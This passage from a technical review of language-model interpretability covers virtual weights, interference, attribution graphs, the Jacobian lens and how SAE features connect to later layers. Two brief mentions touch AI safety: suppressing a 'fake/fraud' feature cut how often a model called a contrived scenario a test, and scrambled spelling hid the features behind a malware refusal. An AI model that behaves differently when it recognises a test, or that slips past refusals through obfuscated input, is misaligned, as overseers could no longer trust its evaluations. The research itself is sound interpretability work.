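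A virtual weight measures only the direct route through the residual stream. An attention head can also copy a feature's signal to another token, and other features can pass it on.

The bigger problem is that almost every pair of features has some virtual weight. In a space as large as Gemma-2-2B's, two random directions are nearly at right angles, but the closest of a million random directions to a given one has a cosine of about 0.1 with it. So a feature's largest virtual weights can come from chance overlap between directions, known as interference. If two features are never active on the same text, the weight between them has no effect. Ameisen and colleagues saw interference in an 18-layer model, where many of the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games led to features with no clear connection to games.

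Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, studied interference in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They rewrote the model as direct links between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs, which gave about 331 million virtual weights. The largest weight from the token "IN" to an output token promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse.

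The researchers scored each weight in two ways. Its helpfulness is how much the model's loss rises when they remove it. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much the output probabilities change:

effectiveness = ½ × average over text of Varₚ(a)

Here a is the vector of the weight's contributions to the logits, and the variance is taken over the model's next-token probabilities p. Suppose that at one position in the text, one weight raises the logit of a token with probability 0.3 by 1, and another raises the logit of a token with probability 0.0001 by 3. Their scores at that position are about 0.105 and 0.00045, so the larger weight's score is over 200 times lower. The "utions" weight is also large but scores low, because other parts of the model reliably outweigh it.

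Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But the remaining 15% still comes to about 50 million weights, in a model with only one layer. In a random sample of weights, nearly half improved predictions on average. Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units for a short description of this model, however one filters the virtual weights.

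Large virtual weights are sometimes helpful rather than misleading. For example, one transcoder feature for Chinese text had its largest weights to the bytes that begin Chinese characters.

### Weighting links by coactivation

Ameisen and colleagues filter out interference by asking how often the two features are active together. Their measure, target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), is

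TWERAₛₜ = Vₛₜ × E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ]

where aₛ and aₜ are the two features' strengths and E is the average over many tokens. The fraction is the average strength of s on the tokens where t is active, with more weight on tokens where t is strong. The target weighting is there because a feature's weak activations are often hard to interpret.

To illustrate, suppose that in 1,000 tokens of text a "green" feature has strength 2 on 10 tokens and is otherwise inactive. It has virtual weights to four later features:

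| Later feature | Virtual weight | Where it is active | Tokens shared with "green" | E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ] | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say "green" | 0.3 | 5 tokens, strength 4 | 5 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Colour words | 0.1 | 50 tokens, strength 2 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Arabic script | 0.9 | 20 tokens, strength 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Say "red" | −0.8 | 5 tokens, strength 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The raw weights rank Arabic script first, and TWERA correctly drops it. But TWERA also drops the link to "red", which could be real. If the "green" feature prevents the "red" feature from activating, the two will never be active together, and the stronger the suppression, the harder it is to detect with TWERA. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and also found that some tiny virtual weights get high TWERA scores, so the ranking can depend more on which features occur together than on the strength of the connection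 between them.

Checking for coactivation doesn't rule out every misleading weight either. In Turner and colleagues' model, one feature is active on newlines in blocks of code, and its largest positive weights come from the token's position. But the attention heads send the same feature a nearly equal and opposite position signal, so the two mostly cancel. The position inputs and the feature are active together, yet those weights explain very little about when the feature is active.

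### Attribution graphs

Virtual weights describe links that a model might use on any text, while an attribution graph describes the links it used on one prompt. Building such a graph from ordinary SAE features is awkward because the MLPs between two layers transform a feature's signal differently depending on the text. Transcoder features avoid this problem because the links between them are linear once researchers freeze the attention patterns and normalisation for that prompt.

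Each edge in the graph equals the earlier feature's activation times the weight connecting it to the later feature, including routes through attention heads. A later feature's raw score is the sum of its incoming edges. The graph also has nodes for the input tokens, the output logits and the transcoder's reconstruction errors. A short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph, typically cutting the number of nodes tenfold while losing about 20% of the behaviour it explains.

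One graph traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. Some features track the last digits and others the rough size of the numbers, and the two paths combine near the end. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 made the model confidently answer 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit was what 9 + 9 would give. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, though by the same reasoning it should have given 92.

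Across many prompts, the graphs predicted the effects of interventions reasonably well. For pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the earlier feature on the later one. Influence along all paths also predicted a feature's effect on the output better than its direct edges or how strongly it activated. When the researchers made the same change in the real model and in the version the graph describes, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, and the predictions got worse over further layers as errors compounded.

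Attribution graphs are good evidence of which nearby components read a feature, but weaker evidence of how the feature affects the model's final output. Researchers can now build these graphs for many open models with the public library from *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), which its developers tested on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

### Picking the feature that steers

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic tested whether downstream links help predict which features steer a model. They began with the two "green" features from the first section. Ranking each one's downstream features by TWERA distinguished the hex-code feature from the colour-naming feature, whose links included a feature that promotes the word "green".

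In a second case, the model answers "blue" when asked the colour of a sapphire, and three features active on that prompt look as if they could be responsible. One links to colours in general. Another has "blue" among its top output tokens but links to the red, green and blue values that screens use. The third links to naming the colour blue. Inhibiting it changes the answer from "blue" to "red", while inhibiting either of the others doesn't change the answer.

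The researchers then collected 10 groups of three to five similar-looking features, where only one feature in each group steered the model on a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates and varied the information it received. The score is the normalised rank of the true steering feature:

(predicted rank − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

A perfect ranking scores 0 and random guessing averages 0.5.

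| Information about each feature | Normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Passages that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Passages and top output tokens | 0.446 |
| Passages and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Opus did little better than guessing with the passages alone. Adding the top output tokens barely helped, while adding downstream features helped more. Even with all three, its score was 0.355, which would rank the right feature between second and third out of five on average.

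The study is also very small, with only ten groups. The researchers repeated each ranking with the candidates in different orders, but that doesn't add groups. If Opus ranked the candidates in each group at random but consistently across repeats, its average score would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.12, which is as large as most of the gains in the table. Comparing the same groups under each condition reduces this noise somewhat. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary, and the result needs a larger test.

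### Describing features from weights alone

Downstream links can also include the output. Liu and Deng's weight-based test required a feature's ten highest-scoring output tokens to be similar in both spelling and embeddings, and its scores to be concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of Gemma-2 features passed. A language model that judged the same features without seeing the results largely agreed with the test (Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged 0.83).

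The share averages a quarter but varies widely with depth. In Gemma-2, it is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end. In Llama-3.1-8B, it starts near zero and climbs to over 50% in the last layer. Liu and Deng also compared encoder directions with the embeddings of input tokens. In Llama, they found many matches in the early layers and almost none after the first third of the model. Llama's early features mostly recognise words, while its late features mostly predict them. Gemma-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the two tests give similar results.

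The test on output tokens, like the logit lens, ignores effects that run through later layers. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, include them. Near a given activation, each later attention or MLP block acts like a matrix J that turns a small change in its input into a change in its output. With two blocks after the feature, the effect on the logits is

Uᵀ(I + J₂)(I + J₁)d = Uᵀ(d + J₁d + J₂d + J₂J₁d)

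where Uᵀ multiplies by the unembedding directions and I leaves a direction unchanged. The first term is the direct effect, which is all the logit lens measures. The other three are indirect effects, through the first block, the second, or both. With 20 layers still to come, there are 40 blocks and about a trillion such paths, but multiplying the matrices adds them all up.

Query Lens also works backwards from the encoder direction to find which input token change would activate the feature most. It produced coherent lists of tokens for features that looked meaningless under the logit lens. But the matrices come from a particular reference text, so a feature's description may change with the text. And because the matrices measure slopes, they can miss effects that appear only with a large change, as attribution can.

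Lee and colleagues noticed that the same feature affects later blocks very differently. They propose that each block reads a feature only through a few dimensions specific to its layer, which they call a channel. They supported this by fitting simple linear maps from features to the blocks' responses. If they are right, two later blocks can read the same feature but respond to different parts of its direction, and counting the blocks that read a feature would miss much of how they differ.

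### Are there hub features?

If a few features had far more downstream connections than the rest, they would be the obvious candidates for causal centrality. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, searched for such features in Geneformer, a transformer model of cells that takes genes as its tokens. Kendiukhov ablated all 4,065 sufficiently active SAE features in layer 5, one at a time, in 20 cells, and counted an edge if the ablation changed a feature in layer 6, 11 or 17 by more than half a standard deviation in a consistent direction.

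This gave 1,393,850 edges. The median feature had 284 and the largest had 2,138, and 72 features (1.8%) had more than 1,000. Even if all 72 had as many edges as the largest, they would account for only 11% of the total, so Kendiukhov's description of them as hubs through which information must flow seems too strong. The edge counts also don't adjust for how strong a feature is, and removing a stronger feature changes the activation more.

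The map is more useful as a warning against studying only well-annotated features. Eight of the 20 most connected features had no known biological function, so an earlier analysis that traced only well-annotated features would have missed them. Researchers who study only SAE features with clear labels could likewise miss highly connected features in language models.

Geneformer is not a language model, so its hubs are not evidence that language models have hubs. No published map of this kind seems to cover a language model. Kendiukhov's map took 17.7 hours to compute. At the same speed, ablating 16,384 features in each of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers would take about 77 days, and possibly longer because text is probably more varied than one type of cell.

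Liu and Deng offer the nearest counterpart. For every pair of features in a layer, they calculated how strongly a token with the first feature would attend to a token with the second in each attention head of the next layer. They call a feature a "key hub" if, in at least one head, the ten features that attend to it most give it more than 25% of their attention on average. They found key hubs at every depth in all three models they studied. Ablating a key hub changed how much later tokens attended to its position, and the median ratio of this change to the change from ablating a comparison feature at the same position ranged from 9 to 37 across tests.

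But each head had only a few key hubs, and these differed between heads. The calculation also considers every pair of features, including pairs that might never occur in the same text, so it can suffer from interference, and it covers only the next layer. In Gemma-2, features that point at clear groups of tokens tended to take part in attention less than other features, so a search based on readable output tokens would tend to miss the features that matter most for attention.

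Whole components of language models show more concentration. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, found that a small part of a model's computational graph, mostly in early layers, can reproduce its most likely next tokens. The parts that matter could differ from text to text, so this result does not show that the model has hubs.

### What the links leave out

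An attribution graph can have accurate edges and still omit how the model chose its answer. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", but it didn't show how the model knew that 1945 was correct. The model had selected that option through its attention patterns, which the graph treats as fixed. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tracing method to explain why each head attends where it does.

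Reconstruction errors also leave gaps. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware written with scrambled capitalization and spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the features behind the refusal came from.

An earlier attempt with ordinary SAEs went worse. In a post on the forum LessWrong, David Udell described a small project that used the gradient method of Marks and colleagues to explain GPT-2 small's next-word predictions on five prompts. The most important feature just before the output matched the model's top prediction on only two prompts, a closing bracket after "Copyright (C" and "question" in a line from *Hamlet*. The three strongest inputs to each of these features did not help explain the predictions, since two had no clear meaning and the third was about casual exclamations. Two of the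 three inputs were the same for both features, although the prompts had little in common.

Ablating features with clear meanings had sensible effects, so the problem was mainly with the links. Udell attributes this to each SAE approximating only one point in the model, and thinks cross-layer transcoders do better because they approximate many layers together. Five prompts on a 2019 model are too little evidence to settle that, but the repeated inputs suggest another problem. A feature that feeds into nearly everything will rank high in many explanations and add little to any of them, so high connectivity could make a feature less useful for explaining a particular output.

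Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether circuits, the sets of parts responsible for a behaviour, recur across examples of a task and differ between tasks. They used six tasks, including addition and science questions, and five models of up to 4 billion parameters. For each example they kept the 10% of parts with the highest attribution, and they defined a task's circuit as the parts kept in at least half of its examples.

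Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks were consistent across a task's examples but not specific to the task. In the median case, 89% of an example's circuit belonged to the task's circuit. But ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. Neuron circuits were specific but not consistent, with 4% reuse in the median case and a 29-point gap in accuracy loss.

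In Gemma-2-2B, the one model where Li and Subramani tried SAE features, feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. Feature splitting, in which one general feature appears in the dictionary as several narrow ones, may be part of the reason. Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single transcoder feature was active on all of them. If a model's general feature for saying "during" is split this way, each example will have a different circuit even if the model does the same thing every time.

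The choice of attribution method also changed the circuits more than the choice of task did. Li and Subramani compared two methods on the same tasks and measured overlap as the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of the two circuits. For heads and MLP blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while circuits that one of the methods found for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. A feature's place in a single graph is therefore weak evidence of its importance until a second method or an ablation confirms it.

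## Do SAE features match the directions that gradients pick out?

Attribution uses a gradient to estimate what an existing feature does on one prompt, but researchers can also use gradients to choose the directions themselves. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used gradients to build one direction for each token in a model's vocabulary. They then tested how strongly later layers read these directions and how many SAE features resemble them. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, where they work.

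An ordinary SAE's loss depends on how often a direction occurs and how much variance it carries, but has no term for the direction's effect on later layers. A gradient depends on how later layers respond to a direction, however rare it is. If an SAE feature also lies along a gradient direction, that is a second, fairly independent reason to think the model uses it.

### The Jacobian lens

A small change to the activation x at position t changes the final-layer activation z at t and every later position. The Jacobian, ∂z/∂x, describes this effect as a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which entry i of z changes with entry j of x.

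Each Jacobian describes one pair of positions in one prompt. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens, over every starting position t, and over every position s from t onwards:

J = average of ∂zₛ/∂xₜ

They then multiplied by the unembedding matrix. For a token with unembedding direction u, the result is

v = Jᵀu

This is the token's J-lens vector. If we ignore the final normalisation, it is the average gradient of the token's logit at the current and later positions. Each layer has its own set of vectors. Scoring an activation against its layer's vectors and listing the highest-scoring tokens shows which words the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. This readout is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The logit lens is the special case in which J is the identity, so it ignores the layers in between.

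Suppose activations have two entries and the unembedding direction for "cat" is (1, 0). The first entry passes through the later layers unchanged. In one prompt, each unit of the second entry adds 2 to the first in those layers, and in another it subtracts 1. The two gradients are (1, 2) and (1, −1), so the J-lens vector for "cat" is their average, (1, 0.5). The logit lens would use (1, 0) and miss the second entry's effect. But the average doesn't show that this effect changes sign between prompts.

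The dot product of an SAE feature's decoder direction with a token's J-lens vector is therefore the feature's attribution for that token, per unit of strength, averaged over many contexts instead of measured on one prompt.

By default, the researchers measured the effect on the second-to-last layer, because including the final block sometimes made the readouts noisier. They also tried holding attention patterns fixed and counting only present or only future outputs, with broadly similar results. With as few as 10 prompts, the J-lens beat the logit lens at finding words that the model had to work out but not say. On two-step questions, ablating J-lens directions changed the output about twice as much as ablating logit lens directions.

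### The J-space

A vocabulary usually has far more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so J-lens vectors overlap. In most layers, a weighted sum of enough of them can produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that are sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, each multiplied by a non-negative number. For example, suppose there are only two J-lens vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a sum may use only one. The J-space is then two rays, and its closest point to the activation (3, 1) is (3, 0). The J-space part of the activation is (3, 0), and the remainder is (0, 1).

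Gradient pursuit finds the J-space part of a real activation by choosing vectors one at a time and adjusting their amounts to fit the activation. Sums of J-lens vectors typically fit activations better than sums of random directions until they included about 25 vectors. The number of distinct ideas is smaller, because vectors for one category, such as animals, often become active together. The J-space part never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explained.

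The J-lens readouts were mostly noise until about layer 38, on a scale where 0 is the first layer and 100 is the last. Between layers 38 and 92, they often included concepts that appeared in neither the prompt nor the next token, such as "spider" for the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the last few layers, they mostly showed the next token. The researchers call the middle band the workspace layers, after global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness in which selected information becomes available to many brain processes at once.

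### How many SAE features line up?

To measure how closely an SAE feature aligns with the J-space, the researchers took the dot product of its decoder direction with every J-lens vector in the layer. This gives one score s per vocabulary token. They then calculated the excess kurtosis of the scores:

κ = average of ((s − mean) / standard deviation)⁴ − 3

The fourth power makes κ very sensitive to extreme scores. If the scores of 50,000 tokens follow a bell curve, κ is about 0. If ten of those tokens instead score 20 times the curve's standard deviation, κ is about 27. A high κ therefore means that a feature affects a few tokens much more strongly than the rest, while a low κ means that its effects are spread across the vocabulary.

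One feature, which Gurnee and colleagues describe as tracking numeric constraints and ranges, has a κ of 20.9, higher than 99.9% of features. Its top tokens are forms of "limit" in several languages. It activates on phrases such as "strictly positive", where the model isn't about to output "limit". Features with a low κ mostly track syntax and bookkeeping, such as the loop variable in a countdown loop (κ = 0.3), Markdown headers in academic papers (0.3) and the first digit of a page range in a citation (0.5). Their top tokens are unrelated to what activates them.

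Some features with a high κ simply push the model to output a particular token next, rather than representing an abstract concept. Gurnee and colleagues call these motor features. They count a feature as motor if, in the passages where it is strongest, the actual next token is among its top ten tokens more than 10% of the time. After they excluded motor features, the share of the dictionary that passed their threshold peaked at about 15%. The features that passed were stronger than average when active, and in later workspace layers they were active less often.

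Most SAE features don't match the directions that the J-lens picks out, but those features can still be important. Hoang and colleagues found that a feature can be essential to a task even if it pushes towards different words in different prompts. Averaging gradients over many prompts would cancel most of such a feature's effects, so it would probably have a low κ. Some low-κ features may also represent concepts that no single token names.

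The J-lens can still help describe individual features. The passages that activated one feature most strongly were about neutron capture, a graph-algorithms conference and the Hubble constant, which suggests a label like "technical writing". But its top J-lens tokens were "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", and it was in fact active on hoax and April Fools' science papers. Suppressing the feature on a contrived scenario reduced the number of responses that described the scenario as a test from 28 to 10 out of 50.

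Transcoder features have separate reading and writing directions, and the J-lens can describe both. For one feature, the encoder direction corresponded to words for water in several languages and to common French words such as "avec", while the decoder direction corresponded to "eau". The feature apparently combines the idea of water with French text and writes the start of the French word for water.

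### Do later layers read these directions more?

The first test of downstream connectivity used the MLP in the next layer. Gurnee and colleagues fed it a single direction v of length one and measured the size of its output, compared with its output for random directions r:

gain = |MLP(v)| / median of |MLP(r)|

J-lens vectors had a gain of about 1 before the workspace layers and up to about 10 within them. The directions that individual neurons in the preceding layer write along had a gain of about 1 throughout.

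They also sorted SAE features by κ into six groups, from the top 1% to the bottom 50%, and sampled 2,000 features from each. The group with the highest κ had the highest gain, while the bottom half had a gain close to that of random directions. In the early workspace layers, the top 1% of SAE features had a higher gain than J-lens vectors. The researchers suggest that these features may lie closer to the directions the model uses, because each J-lens vector has to stand for a single token.

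Gain is only a rough measure, because the MLP receives v alone, without the rest of the activation. Suppose a neuron outputs ReLU(a − 3), and v adds 1 to a. On its own, v has no effect on the neuron, but when a is already 5, it raises the output by 1. Like a virtual weight, the gain also ignores which directions occur together, a problem TWERA was designed to correct. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the gain may differ in real contexts and call it a first-pass approximation.

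A second test compared these directions with the weights of individual neurons. For each neuron, the researchers identified which of the six groups of SAE features contained the direction closest to the neuron's reading direction. If κ made no difference, each group would contain the best match for about 17% of neurons. In the early workspace layers, the highest-κ group contained it for up to 42% of neurons, and the lowest-κ group for 6%. Matches with neurons' writing directions followed the same order but peaked in later layers. Neurons therefore seem to read from these directions in earlier layers and write to them in later ones.

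This count doesn't prove that many neurons read each aligned feature, since a few features could account for most of the matches. To measure individual directions, the researchers also summed each direction's squared cosines with neurons, counting only cosines larger than 99.9% of those for random directions. The median J-lens vector scored well above a random direction, and SAE features with higher κ scored higher. A few very strong matches could still produce a high total, so the result is better evidence that the connections are strong than that there are many of them.

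### Attention heads that relay these directions

Attention heads can carry a direction to other tokens. To find heads that relay J-lens vectors, Gurnee and colleagues scored each head on how much it amplifies these vectors compared with random directions, and on how faithfully it copies them. For the copying score, they checked whether the head's output for each vector was closer to that vector than to the others in the set. They ranked the heads in the workspace layers by the worse of their two results and kept the top 1%, which they call broadcast heads.

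They repeated the search with randomly rotated J-lens vectors, three groups of SAE features, and neurons' writing directions. The heads found for the original J-lens vectors scored clearly higher on both measures than the heads for any other set. Of the three SAE groups, the one with the highest κ had the highest-scoring heads.

Ablating the broadcast heads changed the top J-lens tokens more than it changed the model's next word. In the most affected layers, 67% of the top 25 J-lens tokens remained, compared with 86% after ablating the same number of random heads from the same layers. The most likely next token changed at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. In another experiment, the researchers added a J-lens vector to the activations of a prompt and asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought. Ablating the broadcast heads cut the rate at which the model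 named the injected concept from 54% to 9%, while ablating random heads did not lower it.

J-lens vectors and aligned SAE features connected far more strongly than other directions to the weights that determine what a head copies. They also connected more strongly than random directions to the weights that determine where a head attends, but this effect was weaker.

### Swapping one concept for another

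The strongest evidence for causal influence comes from experiments that swapped two J-lens vectors. The researchers measured how much of each vector an activation contained, exchanged the two amounts, and left the rest of the activation unchanged. An activation with 3 of "Soccer" and 0.5 of "Rugby" would end up with 0.5 of "Soccer" and 3 of "Rugby". When they asked the model to think of a sport and name it, this edit changed its answer from soccer to rugby.

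They then tested whether the J-space mattered more than other directions that represent the same concept. To find a concept's full direction, they recorded the activation just before the model answered a "Tell me about" prompt for the concept, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. The J-space part, a sum of 16 J-lens vectors, accounted for a median of only 6–7% of this direction's variance. They repeated the swaps with each part, scaled to the same size.

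A second experiment used questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as the spider in the question about legs. The probe direction for each intermediate concept was the average activation over prompts that implied it, minus the average over all intermediates. The J-space part of this direction, a sum of 25 J-lens vectors, accounted for 10–15% of the variance.

| What the researchers swapped | Named the new item (in the top five outputs) | Gave the new answer to a two-step question (top output) |
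|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the relevant J-lens amounts held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In both experiments, the J-space part had a much larger effect than the remainder. Holding the J-lens amounts at their original values removed most of the remainder's effect, so the remainder seems to work mainly by changing the J-space in later layers.

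Scaling the parts to the same size is the right comparison for causal centrality, but it changes their original proportions. The J-space part has 6.5% of the variance, and because variance goes with the square of length, it is only about a quarter as long as the remainder. The 59% therefore measures how influential the J-space part is for its size. It doesn't show that this part accounts for most of the effect of an unedited activation.

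The effects of J-lens vectors also depend on what the model does next. When the vector for "France" was swapped for the one for "China" in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent, the model gave the matching fact about China each time. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the model ranked the expected answer first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was applied at double strength. Swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 trials, but swaps between numbers never worked. Swaps worked better when the original concept's J-lens vector was strongly present in the unedited activation.

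Larger calculations gave a similar result. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, replacing the intermediate value 42 with 63 made the model much more likely to answer 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it more likely to answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Later layers therefore applied different operations depending on which intermediate value was replaced. But swapping the inputs 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space. Attribution graphs built from J-lens vectors explained much less than graphs built from learned dictionaries, and most of the influence on the output passed through the remainder.

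The same direction can also have a large effect on one task and almost none on another. Researchers gave a model a Spanish passage and swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one. This changed the model's answer when they asked which language the passage was in, but when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readouts in both cases. An average over ordinary text would miss this difference between tasks.

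### How much follows from the definition?

A token's J-lens vector is an average gradient, so a small push along it raises that token's logit more, on average, than an equal push in any other direction, setting aside the final normalisation. We should therefore expect a swap between "Soccer" and "Rugby" to change which sport the model names. Some of the difference between the J-space part and the remainder also follows from how the two are defined. When a sum of J-lens vectors fits a concept's direction as well as possible, the remainder is at right angles to the vectors in the sum. If those include the vector for the concept's own name, the remainder has, to a first approximation, no average effect on that name's logit, so the remainder's 5% success rate is roughly what we would expect.

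The two-step questions are harder to explain this way. Gurnee and colleagues built the vector for "ant" from its effect on the word "ant", yet swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's answer for the number of legs from 8 to 6. If the vectors for "ant" and "6" overlapped, the swap would add the answer directly. To test this, they compared swaps of the intermediate with swaps of the answer at different depths. The intermediate swaps took effect a median of about 17% earlier, as expected if the model used the intermediate to work out the answer.

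The definition of J-lens vectors may also account for some of their high MLP gain. Suppose the average Jacobian triples the first entry of an activation and leaves the second alone. A token with unembedding direction (0.71, 0.71) then has a J-lens vector pointing along (0.95, 0.32). Almost any token's vector would turn in the same way towards the entry that later layers amplify, so J-lens vectors should tend to have a large downstream effect whatever they represent. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues raise a similar objection in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of invited responses published by Anthropic. They argue that the method should be expected to find vectors with large internal effects, even if each has them in a different way. A useful control would be to apply Jᵀ to random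 output directions and measure the MLP gain of the resulting vectors.

This objection applies less to the SAE results. An ordinary SAE learns its directions without using the model's output, and κ measures how concentrated a feature's effects are, not how large they are, so doubling every score would leave it unchanged. The definition of κ therefore doesn't guarantee that high-κ features have high gain, so the finding that they do is better evidence for downstream connectivity than the gain of the J-lens vectors. The finding also makes κ a possible way to choose SAE features for causal tests, at least in the middle layers.

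Butlin and colleagues also find strong evidence that a set of directions is influential, but only suggestive evidence that these directions form a single system with shared machinery. The broadcast heads could be part of such machinery, but the scores are averages, so the heads might relay only some J-lens vectors or copy them imperfectly. Whether the directions form a single system matters less for causal centrality, since a direction can be central without belonging to one.

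### Concepts without a token of their own

Each J-lens vector belongs to one vocabulary token, so the method has no vector for "photosynthesis" if the vocabulary splits the word into pieces. On one question about photosynthesis, its best match was the fragment "phot". SAE features aren't tied to single tokens, which may partly explain why some had a higher gain than J-lens vectors.

To cover longer words, Gurnee and colleagues built a second set of directions, which they call the template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that would naturally continue with the word, and averaged the model's activations at the end of those passages. The direction for the word is

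(Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_word − μ)

where μ_word is that average, μ is the overall average, Σ is the covariance of the activations, and λ is a small constant. This is a probe direction, since it separates moments when the model is about to say the word from other moments. Under idealised conditions it is also a gradient direction. A result called Stein's lemma says that if activations follow a bell curve and g is the probability of the word, then

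average of ∇g(x) = Σ⁻¹ × average of g(x)(x − μ)

The left side is an average gradient, and the right side points along the difference in means, corrected for covariance. Real activations aren't Gaussian, so the two sets of directions only partly agree.

On single-token words, the template lens and the J-lens performed about equally well. The J-lens got much worse as words got longer, but the template lens did not. Swapping the template direction for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Swapping the J-lens vectors for the first fragments of the two names did not. But the template lens sometimes showed the final answer too early, and it ranked a few words high on many unrelated texts.

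### Replications and repairs

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, wrote *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) at Anthropic's invitation. He found the evidence for a shared store of intermediate results overwhelming, but some of the detailed claims about its properties less convincing. He describes the J-lens as a rough approximation to the model's working memory that will miss some concepts and produce false positives. He expects SAEs to capture more of the important concepts, along with many more unimportant ones.

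Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia fitted a J-lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using 25 prompts. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on which item the model named. The lens also worked on tests with typos and with several languages. The layers again formed distinct bands, with less clean boundaries than in Claude. But the tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes in the setup or because Qwen is a weaker model.

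On the two-step questions, swapping the intermediate worked a little, but swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. If the direction for "Paris" is roughly the direction for "France" plus one for capital cities, then swapping "France" for another country also moves the activation towards a different capital, whether or not the model works out the country first. In Claude, the intermediate swaps took effect earlier and more strongly in the relevant layers, which counts against this explanation for Claude. The review reports no replication of the MLP gain or the broadcast heads, so the main evidence for broad connectivity comes from Anthropic's own models and SAEs.

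The J-lens did much worse in a separate test on GPT-2, which used 60 prompts to compare how highly the J-lens and the logit lens ranked the model's own next token at each layer. The J-lens ranked it lower in all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and in 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. More data didn't help. Skipping the first tokens of each text improved the J-lens's typical rank in early layers from about 8,300 to 400, but the logit lens still did far better. The J-lens also gave lower probabilities to the tokens that came one to five positions later.

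The first result isn't surprising, because Gurnee and colleagues had found the J-lens the worst of three methods at predicting Claude's next token. They consider this an advantage, since a method that predicts the output well can miss the intermediate steps. That argument doesn't fully explain the second result, as the J-lens is supposed to reflect future outputs. But an activation can raise a word's probability while leaving it low, and the GPT-2 test didn't involve swaps, ablations or SAE features. The test is good evidence that J-lens readouts are poor in small, old models, but weak evidence about whether J-lens vectors are causally central in them. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, now hosts J-lenses for 36 open models, so researchers could repeat the gain test with public SAEs.

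Some of the errors come from the averaging. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) reports that most of the Jacobian's size comes from a small share of position pairs, and proposes building the lens from those pairs alone. In October 2026, Anthropic described a related fix called the J++ lens, which groups the activations at each layer, fits a separate Jacobian to each group, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights that mostly discard groups with poor readouts. It also changes how gradients pass backwards through the model and removes spurious tokens. The J++ lens was better than the original at finding intermediate results in a model's reasoning. Since κ depends on the J-lens vectors, a better lens would also change which SAE features count as aligned, and the 15% figure applies only to the original lens.

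## Does training on downstream effects give more causal features?

Several groups have included the model's later computation in SAE training to keep SAEs from using features on directions that later layers ignore. The resulting SAEs preserve the model's output with fewer active features, but the evidence that each feature is more influential is weaker.

### Features that track the input and do nothing

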